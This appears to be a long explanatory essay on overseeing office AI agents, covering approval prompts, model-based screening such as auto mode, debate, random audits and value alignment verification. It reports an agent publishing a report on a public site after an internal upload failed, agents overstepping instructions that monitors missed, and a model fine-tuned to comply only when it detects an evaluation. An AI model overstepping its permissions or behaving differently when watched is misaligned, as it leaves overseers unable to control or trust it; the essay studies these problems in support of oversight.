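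Users may reject a plan because it solves the wrong problem or because they prefer another approach, so a high rejection rate doesn't show that they catch dangerous steps. Anthropic doesn't break down the reasons for rejection. To compare plans with prompts fairly, someone would have to hide a dangerous step in a plan, as Anthropic did with single commands. The agent may also depart from an approved plan when something goes wrong. In one incident Anthropic describes, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed.

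Rejecting a plan doesn't show which step was the problem, so an agent could present the plan first, then ask separately about any step that is hard to undo.

### A model that screens routine cases

If a model handles the routine actions, people have fewer prompts to answer. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has told the US government that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Perplexity and Anthropic both named approval fatigue as a central weakness.

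Auto mode's 89% is strong evidence that a model can notice clearly dangerous commands that people miss. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a model graded the harm.

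Results on harder cases are worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, a request to clean up some proposed code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite their history. Anthropic warns that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

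*Shall We Approve?* (2026) reports much worse performance in an outside test. On one benchmark, auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly blocked 3.9% of their harmless counterparts, so its decisions did not distinguish between them. The best approver, CAPER, blocked 62.7% of the harmful commands and 2.0% of the harmless counterparts. The 89% therefore shouldn't be read as a general catch rate, because the rate depends heavily on which dangerous commands the test includes.

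Backing up the model with a human reviewer adds less protection than one might expect. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 commands in Anthropic's study, and the testers blocked only six of those (5%). They would have blocked about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to the model's. The commands that the model missed were apparently harder for people too.

It may also be a mistake to let people overrule the model. Suppose the model flags 89 of 100 dangerous actions and passes them all to someone who approves 83% of dangerous actions, as the testers did early in a session. About 74 of the 89 would go ahead, whereas automatic blocking would stop all 89. Telling the person that the model had flagged the action might make them more careful, but Yan's results give little reason to expect this. Participants blocked 54% of the overreach when eight routine prompts were removed, compared with 60%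 when they saw every prompt.

Screening also checks something different from what the manager would check. A model can recognise that deleting a production database is dangerous, but it can't detect that this company has a dispute with its caterer. Screening reduces the number of routine prompts, so the manager can give more attention to questions that only they can answer.

### Debate

In a *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a claim and a human judge decides who is right. The judge doesn't have to examine everything, because each side has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little the judge has to read, using the *debate query complexity* of a yes/no question, which is the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to be sure of the right answer.

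Their bound applies to any question that a *circuit* can answer. A circuit is a calculation made up of small steps, or gates, each of which combines two yes/no values into one. If the circuit has s gates, the judge needs to read at most

log₂ s + 3

bits. The proof describes the debate:

1. Alice claims that the answer is no and writes down the result of every gate.
2. Bob either accepts her calculation or points to a gate whose result doesn't follow from its two inputs.
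3. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ s bits, then checks Alice's result for that gate and the two inputs. That takes three more bits.

Bob has an error to point to only if Alice is wrong. In that case, at least one of her gates is wrong or her calculation ends in a yes, and Bob can show this to the judge.

Suppose the office agent has taken 1,000 actions, the manager's blocklist has three features, and the judge must decide whether any action broke the blocklist. Combining three features takes two gates per action, and combining the results for all the actions takes another 999, which makes 2,999 gates. Rounding up to a power of two gives 4,096, or 2¹², so the judge reads at most 12 + 3 = 15 bits. The log contains 10,000 bits, of which 3,000 affect the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the judge must read at least log₂ n bits when the answer depends on n bits,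 so any debate on this question requires the judge to read at least 12.

This saving applies only after the manager's rule is known, because the judge has to know the circuit, which in this example contains the blocklist. Debate can cut the work of checking whether an agent followed the rule, but it doesn't reduce the number of answers needed to learn the rule. The theorem also assumes that both debaters have unlimited ability, that the log is accurate and that the judge reads every bit correctly.

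Because real debaters have limited ability, a dishonest one can build an argument so complicated that its opponent can't find the flaw. This is called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate that avoids it for claims that don't depend too heavily on any single piece of evidence. One debater, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Her opponent, Bob, either wins by showing that her argument would fail if a few of them were wrong, or picks one to examine further. After d rounds, a person judges the one small claim that remains.

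For example, suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support don't support it, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding one of these by picking at random. If Alice claims only 50 papers, one mistake would overturn her majority, and the rules don't allow such a fragile argument.

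In general, Bob's chance of finding a flaw is at least 1/ρ in each round, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. Over d rounds his chance is at least 1/ρᵈ, so the number of repetitions needed grows in proportion to ρᵈ, apart from a logarithmic factor. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, ρᵈ is 64, whereas checking every small claim would mean examining 99³, or about 970,000.

These results assume the human judge is always right. If the judge recognised a flawed claim only 13.6% of the time, Bob would need about seven times as many repetitions to expose a false argument. Wrongly rejecting sound claims would be just as damaging. If Alice lost whenever the judge rejected one of her small claims, and the judge wrongly rejected 3% of sound ones, an honest Alice would lose about 86% of the time over 64 repetitions.

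Li and colleagues prove that, for arguments of this kind, no protocol can do substantially better than ρᵈ if it can only ask for human judgements and assumes nothing about how those judgements are related. Further savings would have to come from known structure in what people judge to be right, as they do when an agent learns a permission rule.

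## Checking that the rule has been learned

Once the questions stop, the agent may have learned a rule that differs from the manager's, or it may not follow the rule it learned. Suppose the manager forbids emailing customer records and the agent emails them anyway. If the learned rule permits the email, the agent needs more answers. If the learned rule forbids it, more answers won't help, because the fault is in the part of the system that should apply the rule.

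Only the first check needs the manager. Software can do the second, which compares decisions with a rule that is already written down. If a table with 1,024 entries sets what the agent may do, a program can quickly compare every entry with the learned rule. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses a separate language model instead. Before each tool call that would change something, the model lists which of the policy's requirements the call meets, then passes or blocks the call. This works for policies that nobody has reduced to ten features, but the checking model can make mistakes too, so it also needs testing.

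### A random audit

An audit of real work tests the rule and the system together. The auditor draws proposed actions at random, asks the manager about each one, and compares the answers with the system's decisions. The sample has to include proposals the system blocked, because a log of completed actions contains no wrongful refusals.

If the system is wrong on a share ε of its work, n random cases show no mistake with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. To keep this below δ, the audit needs

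n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives 298.1, so 299 cases without a mistake give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. The earlier test of a first proposed rule needed 369 cases because it reserved part of the allowed failure probability for later proposals. At the same confidence level, 59 cases without a mistake show only that the error rate is below 5%.

The auditor has to decide how many cases to test and how many mistakes to tolerate before starting. An audit that tolerates one mistake needs 473 cases for the same confidence. Checking the results as they come in and stopping when they look good is much less reliable. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 tasks and recalculated ordinary confidence intervals after every task. The intervals stayed correct throughout in only 53.5% of the audits. A method designed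 for repeated checking stayed correct in 99.5%, but its intervals were wider. Its guarantee covers one frozen agent on independently drawn tasks, so it no longer applies once the developer updates the model.

### An auditor who misses most mistakes

The figure of 299 assumes that the manager recognises every mistake. Vets face the same problem when they try to show that a herd is free of a disease using an imperfect test. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* gives the chance of a positive result for one animal as

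p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp),

where p is the share of animals infected, Se the chance that the test detects an infection and Sp the chance that it clears a healthy animal.

Suppose the system wrongly permits 1% of its cases and the auditor catches 13.6% of those, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands. If the auditor never objects to a permissible action, each case exposes a mistake with probability 0.01 × 0.136 = 0.00136. The audit then needs

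ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.00136) ≈ 2,202 cases.

At one minute each, that takes about 37 hours instead of five. If the auditor is only as alert as the testers were after fifty prompts, when they caught 5%, the auditor would have to check about 6,000.

False alarms complicate this further. An auditor who also objects to 3% of permissible actions would raise about 66 objections in 2,202 cases even if the rule were perfect. The auditor would object to 3.1% of cases under the faulty rule and 3.0% under the perfect one, and telling those rates apart with 95% confidence either way takes about 285,000 cases. Counting objections therefore isn't enough, and someone has to re-examine each one more carefully.

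The auditor's errors also have to be independent from case to case. An auditor who never notices such actions will find none however long the audit is, so an organisation should spread the 2,202 cases over many people.

### What a clean audit leaves out

Suppose the learned rule's only mistake is to permit a catastrophic action that comes up once in 100,000 proposals. The rule is right 99.999% of the time, and an audit of 299 random cases has a 0.3% chance of including that action. The longer audit is more likely to include it, but the weak auditor would probably miss it, so the chance of discovering the mistake is again about 0.3%. To have a 95% chance of discovering it, a perfect auditor would need about 300,000 random cases and the weak auditor about 2.2 million.

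*Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* notes that certainty would require testing every animal with a perfect test. An office agent has only 1,024 kinds of case, so the manager could review all of them, or all of the worst ones. Of these, 128 share three features: the action deletes data, is irreversible and affects production systems. If the manager answers truthfully, 128 questions settle all of these cases, however rarely they come up. If extra risk never turns a no into a yes, one refusal can be enough, because forbidding an action with only those three features also forbids the other 127.

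According to *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, surveys to detect disease can use either representative samples or risk-based ones, which concentrate on the animals most likely to be infected. An organisation checking an AI system could use both approaches, estimating the overall error rate from a random sample and checking every case on a separate list of dangerous ones.

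### A driving test for values

A random audit doesn't use knowledge of how the agent makes decisions. A tester with more of that knowledge can replace hundreds of random cases with a few chosen ones. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020), by Brown and colleagues, develops a short test of this kind and compares it to a driving test.

The model is a points system. The agent describes each situation s by a list of features φ(s) and gives it a reward

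R(s) = w · φ(s),

the sum of the features multiplied by their weights w. It then chooses whatever earns the most reward over time. The human uses the same features but may have different weights. The agent counts as aligned if every course of action that is best by its own weights is also best by the human's.

For example, suppose the manager gives 10 points for a finished task, takes off 1 for every £100 spent, and takes off 4 for every outsider contacted. The agent's own values for these are t, s and c, which the manager doesn't know. Five choices come up at work:

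| Choice | Manager's points | The agent agrees if |
|---|---|---|
| Spend £300 to finish the task, or leave it | 7 or 0 | t > 3s |
| Spend £300 to finish, or contact one outsider to finish | 7 or 6 | c > 3s |
| Contact one outsider to finish, or leave it | 6 or 0 | t > c |
| Contact two outsiders to finish, or leave it | 2 or 0 | t > 2c |
| Finish for nothing, or spend £100 to finish | 10 or 9 | s > 0 |

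An aligned agent's weights satisfy all five conditions, but three questions are enough to check them. If s > 0 and c > 3s, then c is positive. If t > 2c as well, then t is greater than both c and 6s, so the first and third conditions in the table must also hold. An agent with t = 20, s = 1 and c = 5 passes, although its weights differ from the manager's. An agent with t = 10, s = 1 and c = 2 fails, because it would contact an outsider to save £300.

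In general, the tester builds the test as follows:

1. Work out the human's best choice in every situation.
2. For each alternative, write down the condition under which the agent would agree with the human.
3. Remove every condition that the others imply. Linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear constraints, finds these efficiently.
4. Turn the remaining conditions into questions.

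*Value Alignment Verification* proves that the test is exact if the tester can obtain the agent's weights, its rewards for individual situations, its estimates of future reward, or its preferences between two courses of action. No finite number of observed actions can prove exact alignment, because an agent that is indifferent between two actions might take the manager's choice every time during the test and the other one later.

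The length of this test depends on how many conditions survive step 3. Under stronger assumptions, two questions are enough to verify alignment in infinitely many environments, however many features there are. These assumptions are that the agent chooses perfectly by its own weights and shares the human's features, and that the tester is free to design the test environments. That freedom matters because a designed question can offer a continuous range of options. For example, if an agent may pick any mixture of features at a fixed distance from zero, the mixture it prefers lies in the direction of its weights. One choice then reveals the weights up to scale, and the scale doesn't affect any decision. This kind of question can't be put to an office agent, because actions such as deleting a file can't be mixed in continuous amounts.

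In the experiments, a test for a small gridworld (a simulated world of squares) needed two questions, and one for a simulated car needed six. A pilot study with people reached 72% accuracy, far short of the exact result that the theory gives for an idealised tester. Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022) repeated the gridworld work in *[Re] Value Alignment Verification* with code written from scratch. They added more actions, tested rewards that were not simple weighted sums, and still found high accuracy with few false passes or false failures. That supports the method in gridworlds but is not evidence about the driving test or the pilot with people.

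### The fewest demonstrations

We can use the same conditions to teach an agent. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program watches someone act and works out which reward they are pursuing. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the smallest set of demonstrations that conveys how to act. They treat this as a *set cover* problem, which means covering a list of items with as few sets as possible. The items are the conditions that survive step 3, and each set contains the conditions that one demonstration reveals. Their algorithm repeatedly picks the demonstration that covers the most conditions not yet covered.

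For any given number of demonstrations, this greedy method covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best set of that size would cover. Brown and Niekum's guarantee assumes that the demonstrations contain no errors. The method also requires a teacher who already knows the right behaviour, so an agent can't use it to choose its own questions. Researchers can use it to measure how close a questioning method comes to the minimum. On 100 random gridworlds, asking where the worst plausible loss was greatest came close, while asking where the right action was most uncertain ended up no better than random.

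An earlier teaching method shows the danger of stopping too soon. It kept adding demonstrations until its estimate of the remaining uncertainty stopped falling, but a small region of uncertainty can still contain rules that lead to different actions. On 20 random grids of 81 squares, each with eight features, it stopped after an average of 8.5 demonstrated choices, and the learner still chose wrongly in 18.6% of situations. With the set-cover method, which used an average of 17.2 choices, the learner chose wrongly in 0.7%. The set-cover method also took about a second, compared with nearly three hours for the earlier method.

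### Whether language-model agents fit the theory

A language-model agent meets few of these conditions. It has billions of weights, but no single weight is the penalty it assigns to contacting an outsider. A tester can ask the agent which of two plans it prefers, but the answer may change with the wording, and the agent might not act on it.

An AI system may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that if an agent's behaviour can depend on signs of a test, passing a finite set of tests doesn't show whether it will behave the same way elsewhere. An agent that always follows the rule and one that follows it only during tests can produce the same test results. As an example, Santos-Grueiro used ordinary fine-tuning to make a small language model that complied perfectly when prompts openly signalled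 an evaluation but behaved differently when they only implied one.

A failed test still reveals a real fault. A pass is better evidence if the test looks like ordinary work, which is one reason to audit the agent's everyday decisions. If a separate program enforces the learned rule, the method in *Value Alignment Verification* could test that program instead, provided the program is a points system.

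### Proving that a trained model is exactly right

If the checker is a trained model, a set of examples can prove that it computes the intended rule only if the examples rule out everything else the model might compute. They must therefore be a teaching set for the class of possible models, which may be much larger than the class of rules the manager might hold.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, prove that even a slightly larger class can make this impractical. Their simplest case is a circuit of *threshold gates*, each of which adds up weighted inputs and outputs a yes if the total is high enough. Take any rule that such a circuit can compute with at least two layers of gates, and suppose the trained circuit might have one gate more than the limit for the original class. The proof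 then goes as follows:

1. Choose one combination of the n input features. The extra gate can detect exactly that combination.
2. Connect the extra gate to the output strongly enough to override the rest of the circuit. The result is wrong on that combination and right on every other.
3. Do the same for each of the 2ⁿ combinations. Each example exposes only one of these faulty circuits, so ruling them all out takes 2ⁿ examples.

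With ten features, that means all 1,024 cases, and with 40, about 1.1 trillion. Some of these rules need only a moderate number of examples without the extra gate, so the difficulty comes from allowing the gate. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove the same bound for a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind current language models. The bound holds once the model is allowed one extra attention head and six extra numbers in its internal description of each input position.

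Accepting a few mistakes hardly reduces the number of examples needed, which still grows exponentially if the limit on mistakes is fixed or grows only moderately with n. A limit of 1% of all cases requires far fewer examples, but with 40 features it allows 11 billion wrong cases.

The experiments suggest that ordinary training can leave similar faults. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained small transformers to judge whether a binary addition was correct and accepted a model only after it made no mistakes on two large sets of checks. They then tested 150 accepted models at each of three number lengths:

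| Length of the numbers | Accepted models that still made mistakes | Median mistakes in those models |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1 | 2 |
| 10 bits | 10 | 5 |
| 12 bits | 44 | 15.5 |

At 10 bits, no two of the ten faulty models made the same mistake on the test set. Ten chosen examples would expose all ten models, but only someone who already knew the mistakes could choose those examples. A random sample would need 3,010,601 of the 3,145,728 test examples for a 95% chance of exposing all ten, mainly because one model made only one mistake. Sampling only the examples most likely to cause mistakes helped, but at 12 bits one faulty model made no mistakes in that group.

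These models had only about 205,000 parameters each, and the theorem covers everything a model could compute, not just what training usually produces. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis do not settle whether training rules out enough faulty alternatives to make proof easier. For an office agent, the simple way to avoid this problem is to fix the checker's form in advance. If the code can represent only blocklists, ten cases establish which list it contains.

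### Signs that the rule class was wrong

Sometimes the answers show that the manager's rule isn't in the assumed class. Three answers can be enough to rule out a blocklist. For example, the manager might permit touching personal data and permit sending things outside, but forbid doing both. The agent should first recheck those three answers. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, repeating each question afresh until one answer leads by two takes about seven questions in total. If the conflict remains, the agent can move to a class that also allows forbidden pairs. There are 45 pairs of features. If three features are on the blocklist, every pair that includes one of them is already forbidden, which leaves 21 pairs to settle. The agent can still use the old answers because they are about particular cases and don't depend on the assumed class.

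Some managers' rules break even the weaker assumption that extra risk never turns a no into a yes. An IT manager might forbid work on production systems during the day and allow it at night, when nobody is using them. The agent can then learn two nine-feature rules, one for working hours and one for other times. That takes up to 504 questions in total, compared with 462 for one rule.

A wrong class can also show up as mistakes that cluster on one feature. Suppose all eight mistakes in an audit involve contacting a third party, a feature of about half the cases. For any one such feature, this would happen by chance in one of 256 audits with eight mistakes, but with ten independent features, the chance that it happens for at least one is about 4%. The agent can check by asking about the same eight actions without the third party. If the mistakes disappear, the feature may be too broad, for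 example because the manager treats customers and suppliers differently. Splitting the feature in two takes two new questions for a blocklist, but if the agent assumes only that adding a risk never makes a forbidden action permissible, going from ten features to eleven raises the worst case from 462 questions to 924.

A cluster may instead mean that the system has trouble applying a correct rule. *LiveMACE* (2026), which tests AI agents in financial markets, found that their violations were concentrated in a few rules, especially a limit on how much they could put into one asset. Their records suggested that they generally hadn't just ignored the limit. The auditor can tell the two problems apart by checking whether the learned rule gives the right answer in each case the system got wrong. It also helps to count distinct problems, since repeats of a single fault can dominate the total. For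 this reason, *PROBE* (2026), a method for auditing agents that use tools, counts the different policies an agent violates and weights them by severity.

New tools can make the description of actions incomplete. Suppose a new tool lets the agent accept a supplier's contract terms by email. This action may have the same values on all ten features as sending the supplier any other email, so the learned rule permits it. If the manager forbids it, two actions with the same description have different answers.

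The agent will discover this only if it asks about actions that the rule already seems to settle. It should refer a new tool's first actions to the manager, whatever the rule predicts. If the answers conflict, rechecking the two actions takes at least two questions. Adding a feature such as "commits the organisation to a contract" then takes one more question for a blocklist, up to 462 more if extra risk never makes a forbidden action permissible, and 1,024 more if the rule could be anything. The tool also needs its own audit, since its actions were not in the earlier sample. The audit takes 59 cases if 5% error is acceptable.

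### The full bill for the office agent

The total depends on the manager's rule and on how reliably the manager answers. The table compares three kinds of rule and three kinds of overseer. Its figures allow a 5% chance of failing to identify the rule and another 5% chance of failure in an audit for 1% error. Each question counts as one minute.

| Rule and overseer | Questions to identify the rule | Extra questions for errors | Audit | Total | Hours |
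|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist, always truthful | 10 | 0 | 299 | 309 | 5 |
| Blocklist, 10% of answers wrong | 10 | 28 | 456 | 494 | 8 |
| Blocklist, refuses 13.6% of forbidden cases | 10 | up to 360 | 2,202 | up to 2,572 | 43 |
| Three forbidden combinations, always truthful | 65 | 0 | 299 | 364 | 6 |
| Three forbidden combinations, 10% wrong | 65 | 260 | 456 | 781 | 13 |
| Three forbidden combinations, refuses 13.6% | 65 | up to 3,120 | 2,202 | up to 5,387 | 90 |
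| Extra risk never helps, always truthful | 462 | 0 | 299 | 761 | 13 |
| Extra risk never helps, 10% wrong | 462 | about 2,430 | 456 | about 3,340 | 56 |
| Extra risk never helps, refuses 13.6% | 462 | up to 28,644 | 2,202 | up to 31,308 | 522 |

When 10% of answers are wrong, the agent repeats each question until one answer leads by a large enough margin, so those figures are averages. The audit then needs 332 cases because the manager overlooks a tenth of the mistakes. About 33 of these cases will produce a false disagreement, and rechecking them adds roughly 124 questions.

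This calculation assumes that the overseer who refuses only 13.6% of forbidden cases never refuses a permitted one, so a single refusal shows that a case is forbidden. Without a refusal, the agent has to keep asking different people the same question, up to 37 times for the blocklist and 63 times for the largest class.

For a truthful manager with a blocklist, the audit accounts for 97% of the questions. It checks whether the assumptions about the rule are true. If they are, the audit adds nothing, because ten answers have already identified the rule. In the largest class, identifying and auditing the rule takes 761 questions, only about a quarter fewer than asking about all 1,024 cases, which would require no assumptions about the rule. With 10% of answers wrong, asking about every case takes about 6,400 questions, nearly twice the figure in the table.

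The organisation can shorten the audit by accepting a higher error rate on ordinary work and checking the dangerous cases directly. For a truthful manager with a blocklist, this takes 197 questions, or a little over three hours. Ten questions identify the rule, 59 test random cases, and 128 cover every case of irreversible deletion on production systems. The result is 95% confidence that the overall error rate is below 5%, and a direct answer on every deletion case.
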